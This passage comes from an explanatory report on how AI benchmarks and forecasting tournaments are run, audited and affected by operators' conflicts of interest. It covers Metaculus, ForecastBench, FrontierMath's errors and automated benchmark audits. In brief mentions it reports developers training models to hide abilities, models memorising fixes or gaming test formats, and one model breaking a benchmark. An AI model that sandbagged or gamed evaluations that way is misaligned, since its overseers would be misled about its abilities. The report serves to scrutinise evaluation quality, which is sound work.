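SWE-2 had ranked third on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, with 50.0%. All eight models scored lower on the new version, but SWE-2 fell by 26 points, compared with 19 for Grok 4.7, which had scored slightly lower than SWE-2 on the old one. Cognition published these results even though they made its own product look worse. SWE-2 may have dropped further because Cognition had tuned it to do well on the earlier test, deliberately or not. It may also be a weaker model that struggles more with the new version's larger tasks.

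### The case for tests built by developers

Developers often know best what their models can almost do, and they can try tests on models that nobody else has. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues list expertise and low cost among the advantages of having AI companies develop evaluations, and conflicts of interest and weaker oversight among the drawbacks. They want publicly accountable bodies to play a larger part where the risks are most serious.

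Good tests are also expensive. SWE-bench Verified took more than 5,000 reviews by programmers. For FrontierCode 2.0, more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task. Few universities could pay for that, and an outside operator might have to ask AI companies for the money anyway.

Companies also need accurate results for their own decisions. OpenAI argues that flawed tests can distort its research priorities and its judgement of whether a model is safe to release. It had a particular reason to want accurate results from SWE-bench Verified, because a high score helped to sell a model but also counted as evidence that the model was becoming more dangerous. When a test measures only danger, a company gains from a low score, and Thurnherr and colleagues note that developers can train models to hide their abilities.

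A company can get accurate results for its own use without publishing them, and it can also publish scores that nobody else can check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for the previous model. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and did not say what the tasks were or who had checked them.

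## Forecasting tournaments whose operators also compete or sell forecasts

Anyone can check whether an election forecast came true, unlike OpenAI's score on Expert-SWE, which only OpenAI can check. Forecasting tournaments also avoid contamination, because the answers don't exist when the forecasts come in. Metaculus, which runs a well-known series for AI, calls this kind of test "guaranteed leak-proof".

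The organisations that write tournament questions and decide how each one came out are often in the forecasting business themselves. Metaculus enters its own AI systems in its tournaments, hires the human professionals it compares them with, and sells forecasts. FutureSearch, a start-up, sells AI forecasts and runs its own benchmark of forecasting ability. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes half of its questions from other platforms. Nobody has shown that any of the three has biased a result.

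### How forecasts become scores

A forecaster's Brier score is the average squared error of their forecasts, so lower is better. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, they can expect a score of 0.21 by forecasting 70% and a higher score with any other forecast. Forecasting 50% every time guarantees a score of 0.25. A low score may just mean that the questions were easy, so Brier scores are comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions or somebody has adjusted for difficulty.

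Metaculus compares forecasters directly. Its head-to-head score uses the probabilities that A and B gave to whatever actually happened:

score of A against B = 100 × ln(p_A / p_B)

Suppose the professionals give an event a 90% chance and the bots, AI systems that submit forecasts automatically, give it 80%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8/0.9), or −12. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.2/0.1), or +69, because they gave that outcome a 20% chance and the professionals gave it only 10%. A forecaster's peer score on a question is the average of these comparisons with every other entrant, and the peer scores on a question add up to zero.

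Head-to-head losses have no limit, unlike Brier scores, which can't be worse than 1. A forecaster who gave a 0.1% chance to an event that happened loses 461 points to one who gave it 10%. One confident mistake, or one wrong ruling, can outweigh months of good forecasts.

### What one ruling can change

A forecaster who says 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the answer is yes and 0.81 if it is no. In a contest of 50 questions, about the length of a Metaculus Cup season, reversing the ruling on one such question would change the forecaster's average by 0.016. That is most of the 0.020 gap between the best AI model on ForecastBench and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, in October 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters.

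A reversal usually has less effect on the gap between two entrants, because the same ruling applies to both. If A forecast p and B forecast q, changing the answer from yes to no raises A's score relative to B's by 2(p − q). If they forecast 90% and 80% on one of 50 questions, the gap between their averages moves by 0.004. To close a gap of 0.02, an operator would need one debatable question on which the two disagreed by 50 percentage points, or five on which they disagreed by ten.

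Head-to-head scores are more sensitive to a reversed ruling, which would move the score by 81 points with the same two forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that Metaculus's professionals beat its best bots by 0.26 points per question, or about 26 points if they answered the usual 100 or so questions. Reversing one ruling could have put the bots ahead, although either lead could have been due to luck.

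In early 2025, Metaculus asked whether one of its own bots would finish in the top 100 of its Quarterly Cup, and the bot did. Metaculus reports that the professionals had put the chance at 0.7% and the bots had put it at 81%. If those were the forecasts that counted, the bots gained 475 points on this question and would have lost 165 if the answer had been no. Wilson and Bash report that the professionals answered 100 questions that season, so the difference between a yes and a no was 6.4 points per question when averaged over the season. The professionals won the comparison by 17.7 points per question. Metaculus organised the cup, ran the bot, asked the question and ruled on the answer. There was little room for a biased ruling because the answer came from a published ranking, but whoever runs a bot can also influence how well it does.

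Metaculus's administrators can edit any question at any time. According to the site's FAQ, they take "great care" not to change the terms after forecasting has begun, though Metaculus allows it where necessary. They can also annul a question, which removes it from everyone's score. In spring 2026, they annulled 30 of 327 tournament questions, but only one of the 100 that the professionals also answered. If the problems had been spread evenly, about nine of those 100 would have been annulled, and so large a difference would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The reason may be innocent, since the professionals spend up to three days on a question and can comment on it, so staff may hear about a flaw in time to fix it. But annulments help decide which bots win prizes, and an operator could use them to remove questions that a favoured entrant got wrong.

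Software can rule on individual questions in place of people. In MiniBench, Metaculus's series of two-week contests, software both writes and resolves the questions, although Metaculus (2026) expects the results to be slightly noisier. ForecastBench generates half of its questions from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and the answers appear in the same databases.

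The other half come from forecasting platforms, including the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes how people on prediction markets exploit rules that don't match the common-sense meaning of a question. In rare cases, they have threatened journalists to keep information out of the news. ForecastBench collects the outcomes along with the questions, as Epoch AI explains, so a bad ruling on one of these platforms can affect AI models' scores.

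### Who writes, competes, rules and sells

| Operator | Questions | Rulings | Own systems it scores | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Mostly staff, some from users | Staff, or software for MiniBench | 65 bots in spring 2026 | Sells forecasts and evaluations; receives donations from model developers |
| FutureSearch | In-house | In-house | Its own forecasting systems | Sells the kind of product its benchmark measures |
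| Forecasting Research Institute | Software and four outside platforms | Databases and the outside platforms | Baseline models | Relies on platforms with interests of their own |

None of the three builds leading language models or runs a betting market. Model developers take part as entrants and donors, and prediction markets supply questions and prices.

Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. In *Work With Us*, it offers customers a complete evaluation of their forecasting systems, from writing and resolving the questions to improving the prompts. A customer could therefore pay Metaculus to improve a bot and then enter that bot in Metaculus's public tournament. Metaculus also sells its professionals' forecasts and runs tournaments for clients, and it names the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the investment firm Bridgewater among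 its clients.

A win for the professionals helps Metaculus sell their forecasts, while a win for the bots makes its AI services more attractive. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate money or credits that help entrants pay for AI models, and each would presumably like its own models to do well. Free credits can improve a company's chances by getting more bots to use its models. In the spring survey of outside bot makers, the ten best-placed respondents all used a recent GPT model. Metaculus's own bots give a better comparison between model developers, because most share one prompt and differ only in the model.

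Those bots can't win prizes, and Metaculus publishes their code and prompts. It also made the code of its whole site public in 2024. Metaculus has reported results that were unfavourable to its own side. One of its bots won the tournament in early 2025, but Metaculus reported that spring 2026 was the first time none reached the top ten. It also found that AskNews, the search service that supports its tournaments and supplies most of its bots, was no better than competing services.

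Metaculus's own bots can affect who wins even when they don't win themselves. Metaculus ranks bots by their total peer score, which depends on how good the other entrants are. Its own bots made up more than a third of the field in spring, and the best of them came 18th. Weak opponents raise a good bot's score on each question it answers, so good bots that skip questions fall further behind. The entrant futuresearch had a high enough average score for the top five but came 41st, because it answered only 51 of the 297 scored questions. Metaculus ranks by totals so that a bot can't win by getting lucky on a few questions.

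FutureSearch's co-founder and chief executive, Dan Schwarz, used to be Metaculus's chief technology officer, and six of the ten people on FutureSearch's team page once worked at Metaculus. They may know better than other entrants how Metaculus writes and judges questions, though nobody has shown that this has helped the company. In The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Schwarz declined to compare the leading AI labs because of confidentiality agreements with a few of them. Readers of FutureSearch's rankings therefore can't tell which of the ranked developers it works with. The company also trades on Polymarket and Kalshi.

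The Forecasting Research Institute has the strongest safeguard of the three because it publishes ForecastBench's code and data, which outsiders have used to recalculate its scores. Entrants include xAI and Google DeepMind. Some teams stay anonymous, but readers can still display their scores, unlike those of variants that a company withdraws from Chatbot Arena. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, has become one of the benchmark's sharpest critics, even though it grew out of research on superforecasters by Philip Tetlock, one of ForecastBench's creators.

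### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

In most seasons since mid-2024, Metaculus has compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on about 100 questions. It combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and calculates the bot team's head-to-head score. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
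|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be luck. The summer gap is tiny, but the estimate is imprecise. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would end up at least this far apart about 94% of the time. This implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either the professionals or the bots could still be better by several points.

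Metaculus picks its team of ten bots by their results on the questions they don't share with the professionals, of which there were 227 in spring 2026 before annulments. Picking the team on the shared questions would have inflated its score, since some bots would have been chosen because they were lucky on those same questions. The rule excluded two strong bots, cassi and jonahSingerbot, which both ranked in the top ten on all questions together and earned more points on the shared questions than six of the bots that made the team. A company can still improve its chances by entering several bots, as Preseen did in spring, for the same reason that testing many variants helps on Chatbot Arena.

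The bots' score also depends on the size of the team. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Metaculus had used teams of ten before, so it did not choose the number to produce a close finish. But the claim that bots have caught up with professionals is true only of a carefully selected group of bots. Individual professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four.

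An operator can also change the winner of a close contest by choosing which types of questions to ask. In spring, the bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on questions with numerical answers. If Metaculus had asked equal numbers of yes-or-no and numerical questions and no others, these averages would have given the bots a lead of about half a point. The samples are small, so the differences between question types may not last.

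Some bot makers had also found a way to raise their scores on numerical questions without improving their forecasts. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as Airbus's aircraft deliveries in a month, they put all their probability on whole numbers. People drawing a curve on a screen could not easily do the same. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it noticed. The change removed the bots' unfair advantage, but it also shows that tournament operators make judgement calls well after the rules are written.

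The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes, so they could use slightly more recent news, but they couldn't see the professionals' answers.

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete in one ranking. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, considers AI and the best humans close in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), after arguing a year earlier that AI could not compete with them. By August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that bots finished first and second in September, the first time that AI had won. With only about 50 questions a season, luck plays a large part in who comes first, but it is less likely to explain why so many bots were near the top.

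### The parity claim on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had likely caught up with superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI, a company that makes forecasting bots. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

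The institute tested whether each system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but a slightly less accurate system could easily produce them too. The institute acknowledged that its results fit equal accuracy better than superior accuracy.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected a week later that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating. The AI systems had kept improving since then and answered different questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in showing that people are still better, but the institute also cautions that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also pointed out that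 Metaculus's professionals had always won "by a large margin". That was true of the results published by then, but Metaculus reported the much closer spring result in September.

Other critics have argued that the comparison is unfair to AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute published its October 2025 results, a reader objected that it had compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd, which tends to be more accurate than one person's. Cassi's system combines several models, so this objection applies less to the 2026 claim.

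Good Judgment's most serious objection was that the systems might just be copying market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market's probability from ten days before the forecasts are due. The superforecasters saw it too. Dominus (2026) checked how much the entrants had added to these prices in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data. To allow for differences in difficulty, ForecastBench subtracts the market's own Brier score on each question from the entrant's and converts the result to an index on which higher is better. Copying the price shown would score about 70.9, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

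Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been given. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Some entries look a lot like copies of that price. One anonymous system, red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of its forecasts. But copying alone can't explain Cassi's lead, since even the more up-to-date price on the due date would have scored only 72.3.

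Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. Each had a statistically significant lead when tested on its own, without the correction. Dominus considers these separate tests fair because other people had already singled out both. That reasoning works for the superforecasters but is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for topping the same leaderboard, and the leader among hundreds of entries has usually had some luck.

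Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had received a different mix of easy and hard questions. Correcting for the market's certainty changed their average lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. This answers one part of Good Judgment's objection, but it can't show how well superforecasters would do today or as a team.

The superforecasters' sample is also small. Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026, compared with 521 database questions. Each group counts for half of the overall score, so one market question has about nine times the weight of a database question. If the superforecasters had forecast 90% on a market question, changing its ruling from yes to no would add 0.007 to their overall Brier score, a third of the gap reported in October 2025. Subtracting the market's score gives some protection against a wrong ruling, because the ruling changes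 both scores. If the market's forecast had been 80%, the net change would be less than 0.002.

Readers can also misread the index. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their lead over the market had barely changed. The score fell because the institute converts Brier scores to the index using the average difficulty of all questions so far, which had risen. The order of the entrants didn't change, but anyone who compared an AI system's August score with the superforecasters' April score would have concluded that the humans were well ahead.

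Good Judgment has a larger conflict of interest when it scores its own forecasters. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market over 16 elections. About three quarters of that gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters were more confident than the market in the Democrats who won. One correct judgement about the national mood could explain their advantage in all three states. The forecasts and results are easy to check, but Good Judgment chose which of its forecasts to compare with the market and publish.

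### Backtests and trading profits

A live tournament takes months, and by the end newer models have replaced the ones it tested. *Backtesting* avoids the wait by scoring a system on events whose outcomes are already known, while trying to hide those outcomes from the system. FutureSearch calls this pastcasting. Its benchmark, Bench to the Future, gives models a snapshot of the internet from some months earlier. Schwarz says FutureSearch ranked Claude Fable within 24 hours of its release.

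The main danger is *leakage*, when information from after the forecast date reaches the system. The model may have read about the outcome in training, or a search engine may return an article with the wrong date. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured a 52% gap in Brier scores between models that had to pretend not to know the outcome and models that didn't know it.

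Phan and colleagues claimed that their system beat the crowd of human forecasters on Metaculus in a backtest of 177 questions, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). But they had recalibrated the system's forecasts, and not the crowd's, using Platt scaling, a method that makes forecasts more or less extreme to fit past results. A simple version raises the odds to a fixed power. A power of 1.5, for example, turns odds of 4 to 1 (80%) into 8 to 1 (89%). Before recalibration, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Recalibration is a legitimate part of a forecasting system, but the comparison can't show whether the AI or the adjustment produced the better result, or whether a recalibrated crowd would have won.

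The lead of 0.0018 was also tiny for so few questions. If the difference between the two sides' Brier scores typically varied by 0.1 from question to question, the standard error would be 0.0075, about four times the lead. The researcher Danny Halawi tested the system on other questions and could not reproduce the result. He also suspected leakage through misdated search results.

AIA Forecaster, another AI system, scored 0.108 in a backtest on two rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers checked for leakage and found it in 1.65% of search results. If the system would otherwise have scored 0.111, knowing the answers to 2.7% of the questions would have lowered its score to 0.108. The developers don't report how many answers the leaks revealed, and one forecast can draw on many search results. They also tested the system live on 64 prediction-market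 questions in August 2025, but acknowledged that this was too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

Several critics of these backtests have interests of their own. Halawi helped create ForecastBench, which promotes live testing. Metaculus runs live tournaments and says it distrusts claims based on backtests until systems prove themselves in such tournaments. FutureSearch published a detailed critique of other people's backtests but relies mainly on its own to judge its systems. These interests don't make the criticisms wrong. Anyone can confirm from the published figures that Phan and colleagues' system was behind before the adjustment.

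The Financial Times ran its own backtest on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls against leakage. According to Good Judgment, the AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. A newspaper has less to gain from the result than a seller of forecasts, but central-bank decisions are a narrow test.

Companies also point to their profits. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another reported beating the stock market by 25%. FutureSearch gave the blog access to its system for the same article. Profits are hard to fake over a long period, but founders whose systems lost money have little reason to report the losses. Schwarz adds that most AI systems that make money on Polymarket exploit price differences or react quickly to news, and don't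 predict any better than other traders.

Schwarz also thinks that none of ForecastBench, Metaculus's tournaments, or trading profits is very credible evidence on its own. Bench to the Future produces results faster than any of them, but FutureSearch controls the questions, the snapshots and the scoring, and it benefits if its own systems score well. Outsiders could test whether the benchmark measures forecasting ability by checking if the systems it ranks highest also do well in later live tournaments that FutureSearch doesn't run.

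## How mistakes in the tests are found and corrected

A wrong answer key in a mathematics or coding benchmark distorts scores until somebody rechecks the question, whereas events eventually show whether a forecast was right. If the test is private, often only the operator can recheck it. Epoch AI rechecked FrontierMath in 2026 and found errors in 42% of the problems. AI companies had begun citing FrontierMath scores a year and a half earlier.

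### FrontierMath's second version

Early human reviews had found mistakes in about one in 20 problems, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by Digital Applied, a consultancy that sells model evaluations. Such estimates tend to be too low because reviewers miss some mistakes, which is easy to do when a problem takes a specialist hours to solve.

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores after a full human review. It didn't say in the notice that any outsider had alerted it to the errors. It released the corrected version on 12 June.

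| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share of version 1 with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The flags in May covered about a third of the 350 problems, or roughly 117, and the final count of faulty problems was 147. Even if every flag in May was right, about 30 more faulty problems were found in the following month.

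Outsiders could not have found most of these errors, because they could read only 12 of the problems. OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark, was much better placed to find them, since it had the solutions to 265 problems in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI also had a reason to look for mistakes, because they were probably lowering its models' scores, but it is not known whether the company noticed any.

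Publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that someone will catch a mistake in it. In early 2026 Epoch AI corrected the wording of a problem from a public set dated February 2025. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as printed, but Epoch AI had intended a different answer.

### How the scores moved

Scores rose across the board after the corrections and the order of the models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, which would be surprising if Epoch AI had used the corrections to please OpenAI. But the public can't check the corrections, because nearly all the problems are still private and the published list of changes gives only totals. The outside party best placed to check them is OpenAI, which has access to some of the problems but also has its own models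 in the rankings.

Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on Tier 4 in April and 72.5% in June, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. The April score is equivalent to solving 17 of the 48 private problems. If all 19 faulty problems were private and GPT-5.5 failed every one, it solved 17 of the 29 sound problems, or 59%, and should score about the same on the corrected test. The errors would then explain about 23 points of the 37-point rise, or more if the repaired problems were unusually easy. The rest could be luck or a difference in settings between the two tests.

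The errors also change the interpretation of an older finding. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models available that year could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. Over many runs, the models had together solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) at least once. The audit later found that 57% of the problems in those tiers had been free of errors. The match may be partly a coincidence, but errors in the test probably explain much of what looked like a limit of the models.

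Wrong answer keys could help settle whether OpenAI gained from seeing the solutions. FrontierMath's answers are almost impossible to guess, so a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key has either made the same mistake as the problem's author or seen the key. Epoch AI could count how often this happened on version 1 with OpenAI's models and with models from Google and Anthropic, which never had access to the solutions. The June announcement reports no such comparison.

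For Epoch AI's benchmark of unsolved problems, models write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. But if a problem is mistranslated into Lean, a valid proof will prove the wrong thing. Epoch AI took 50 of the translations from a Google project and had AI write the other 18, and it warned that errors might remain. Because the problems are public, rival companies can look for mistakes.

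### An AI audit of 168 benchmarks

AI reviewers can check far more tests than people could read. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Auto Benchmark Audit that checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The researchers took the benchmarks from five recent model launches and from papers accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, and left out tests with subjective grading.

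One AI agent downloads a benchmark's files and lists them in a standard form. A second agent then reads each task and looks for three kinds of fault. The instructions may leave out something the grader requires, such as how to sort a list. The computing environment may lack something the instructions rely on, such as a program the model is supposed to use. Or the grader may reject right answers, accept wrong ones or contain a wrong answer itself. For each fault, the second agent has to cite the file that shows it, rate its severity and suggest a repair.

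The system found major faults, which make a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Major faults were least common in mathematics (13% of tasks) and coding (14%), and most common in safety tests (42%), followed closely by medical tests. Many safety tests use AI judges or long marking schemes, and about half of their faults concerned the grading.

Wang and colleagues tested the system's reliability by comparing its findings with three lists of flaws that other people had compiled. The best list covers Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line tasks. The test's maintainers had proposed repairs without knowing about the audit. In the table below, the lower figure in each range counts only full matches, and the higher figure also includes partial matches.

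| Benchmark | Known flaws | System's findings | Known flaws it found | Findings that matched a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 24 | 67–81% | 58–71% |
| BixBench (biology) | 24 | 28 | 63–79% | 50–71% |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 12 | 27 | 83–92% | 41–52% |

Wang and colleagues checked by hand 11 findings on Terminal-Bench 2 that matched nothing on the list, and upheld eight or nine. The system also flagged both tasks that OpenAI cited as examples when it withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified.

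The figure of 25.7% is a rough estimate, though these results support it better than they support the list of faulty tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, the system reported 24 flaws where the maintainers had found 21, so its false alarms and misses nearly cancelled out. On ScienceAgentBench, it reported more than twice as many flaws as the list it was checked against, although some of its findings described the same flaw. The comparison also used an older Claude model than the main audit did, and on Terminal-Bench 2 the system could read records of past runs, which it did not use in the main audit.

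When Wang and colleagues dropped the tasks they had identified as faulty, the models' average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. A rise like this doesn't prove that the tasks were broken. If a model solves 80 tasks out of 100 and an auditor removes ten that it failed, its score rises to 89%, whether those ten were broken or just hard. The rise in FrontierMath scores is stronger evidence because Epoch AI repaired most of the faulty problems instead of dropping them, and models apparently then solved many of the repaired ones.

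The audit may also be biased towards some models. It mainly used Claude Opus 4.7, whose maker, Anthropic, has models on many of the leaderboards concerned. If Claude tends to flag tasks as broken when it can't solve them, removing those tasks will raise Claude's rank. The AI that helped Epoch AI review FrontierMath could have had the same bias, but Epoch AI's notice doesn't name it. One safeguard would be to repeat the audit with another company's model and drop only the tasks that both models flag. Four of the seven researchers also list an affiliation with Together AI, a company that sells access to open models. The team has released all its findings and the auditing tool, so others can repeat the work.

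### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

The Stanford AI Lab describes a way to find suspect questions using only a table of which models got which questions right. If a test measures one underlying ability, models that do well overall should also do better on each question, so a question that the best models fail and the worst ones pass is suspect. The method flags questions whose results correlate negatively with the total score or with the results on other questions, and the most suspicious ones go to an expert.

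Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks. They confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 (84%) on one benchmark and in a smaller share on each of the others. These figures don't measure how many flawed questions the method missed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, people had already identified 88 bad questions out of 997. None of the statistics used to flag questions found all 88, and each found a somewhat different set.

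The statistics can't show what is wrong with a question. In a Thai exam, a Thai-speaking expert found that scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as the one for three. Elsewhere the fault was in the grading software, which might accept "4" but not "$4.00". Such errors can greatly change rankings when models' scores are close. DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second-highest on GSM8K after the test was cleaned up.

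The method could help with private tests, because an operator could publish the table of right and wrong answers without revealing any questions. But it would not have found many of FrontierMath's errors. If the answer key is wrong and nobody can guess the answer it lists, every model fails, and results on that question can't correlate with anything else. Comparing the models' answers is more useful for that kind of error. When several companies' models give the same "wrong" number, as happened with FrontierMath's misworded public problem, somebody should recheck the question.

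### Benchmark Reviews and audit trails

In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which publishes verdicts on benchmarks, including those made by others. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the project as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Readers can filter Epoch AI's list of benchmarks by three verdicts: "verified", "flawed" and "not enough information". The third could put useful pressure on operators who keep their tests secret, since they would have to disclose more to get a better verdict.

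Epoch AI has a conflict of interest because it builds benchmarks as well as reviewing them. A harsh review of another mathematics test would make its own FrontierMath look better, and in reviewing FrontierMath it would be judging its own work. It has been fairly open about its failures. The newsletter that announced the reviews also reported that GPT-6 Astra had found a way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark. But the first version of FrontierMath would have deserved the label "flawed" for most of its existence, and Epoch AI did not know it. An outside reviewer would be a better judge of Epoch AI's tests, but under the original contract would need OpenAI's permission to read FrontierMath's private problems.

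Ganhotra wants operators to publish the evidence along with the score, and proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". According to Ganhotra, the trail should report:

- how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed
- which unstated requirements the tests check for
- what the operator did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest

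SWE-Bench Pro shows why the second score matters. OpenAI judged about 30% of its public tasks broken, yet the best score on the full public set had reached 80.3%. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would have scored about 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have memorised the fixes, or the tests may have been too lenient. A separate score on the sound tasks would show how much of the 80.3% came from them.

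Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal tests, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE and CursorBench, which is run by the coding-tool maker Cursor. For now, the companies mostly rely on footnotes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it published the SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note that labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

A full audit trail is possible, at least for a small test. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten problems in early October 2026, and 30 experts graded the anonymised solutions. Within two weeks it had published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the source code, the costs and the system logs. Anyone who doubts a grade can read the proof and the referee's reasons. But because the problems are now public, the project needs new ones for every round. Ten problems are also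 too few to show much about small differences between systems.

### What an audit of the questions can't find

All these methods examine the test, so they can reveal a wrong answer or a broken task, but not who paid for the test, who saw the questions early or how many runs an entrant discarded. Even if Epoch AI had corrected every error in FrontierMath in November 2024, readers would still not have known that OpenAI owned the problems. These methods also couldn't have revealed Meta's private variants on Chatbot Arena, which has no fixed questions or answer key to check.

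Ganhotra's list would not have exposed either arrangement, but it could be expanded to cover them. An operator could also publish its funding, the names of everyone who saw the questions before the test, and the number of versions each entrant tried.

A false entry in such a log would be much harder to catch than a wrong answer key, because any competent mathematician can recheck a published problem, but nobody can recheck a run that the operator left out. The log would be more convincing if somebody else kept it, or if the operator could not alter it without leaving a trace.

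## Technical ways to take scoring out of the operator's hands

An operator can let outsiders inspect much of its work without revealing the questions. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose that operators hide a benchmark's content (the questions, answer key and scoring rules) and publish its design (the ability the operator wants to measure and the evidence that the test measures it).

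Their model is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US standards agency NIST tests face-recognition software in a similar way. It often keeps its test data secret even after a round ends, and in its reports it analyses the software's errors as well as ranking the vendors.

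Publishing a test's design lets outsiders judge whether the test suits its purpose. *The Benchmark Ceiling* also favours disclosing procedures rather than live questions. It would have the published design include the spread of difficulty, the date of the last real update, and the credentials and pay of the experts who wrote the hardest questions. But readers would still have to trust the operator to keep the questions secret and run the test as described.

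One part of the Stanford-led proposal would make operators harder to check. Truong and colleagues count the scoring formula as content to be kept secret, and argue that Chatbot Arena's public formula invites companies to optimise for it. In the economic models they cite, people game a test less when they don't know how it weights its parts. But those models cover cheating by entrants, not favouritism by the examiner. If Artificial Analysis hid the weights in its Intelligence Index, it could change them to suit a customer without anyone noticing.

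Hiding the questions doesn't always make scores more meaningful. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated 13 benchmarks with public and with private questions, and compared models' scores with how well the models satisfied users. On three benchmarks, the gap between scores and user satisfaction was wider with private questions. Reasoning counted for more on the private questions, and the simulated companies were strong at reasoning, so scores rose although the models had not improved.

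### Sealing questions and forecasts with a hash

A *hash function* turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "abc" into 64 characters that begin with ba7816bf. Anyone can calculate a fingerprint instantly, but it is impractical to recover an unknown long text from its fingerprint or to find two texts that share one. People can therefore commit to a text without revealing it by publishing its fingerprint.

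Suppose a forecaster called Ana wants to enter a forecast of 70% without letting rivals copy it. If Ana publishes the hash of "70%", a rival can hash "0%", "1%" and so on up to "100%" and see which of the 101 results matches. Ana needs to add a random value:

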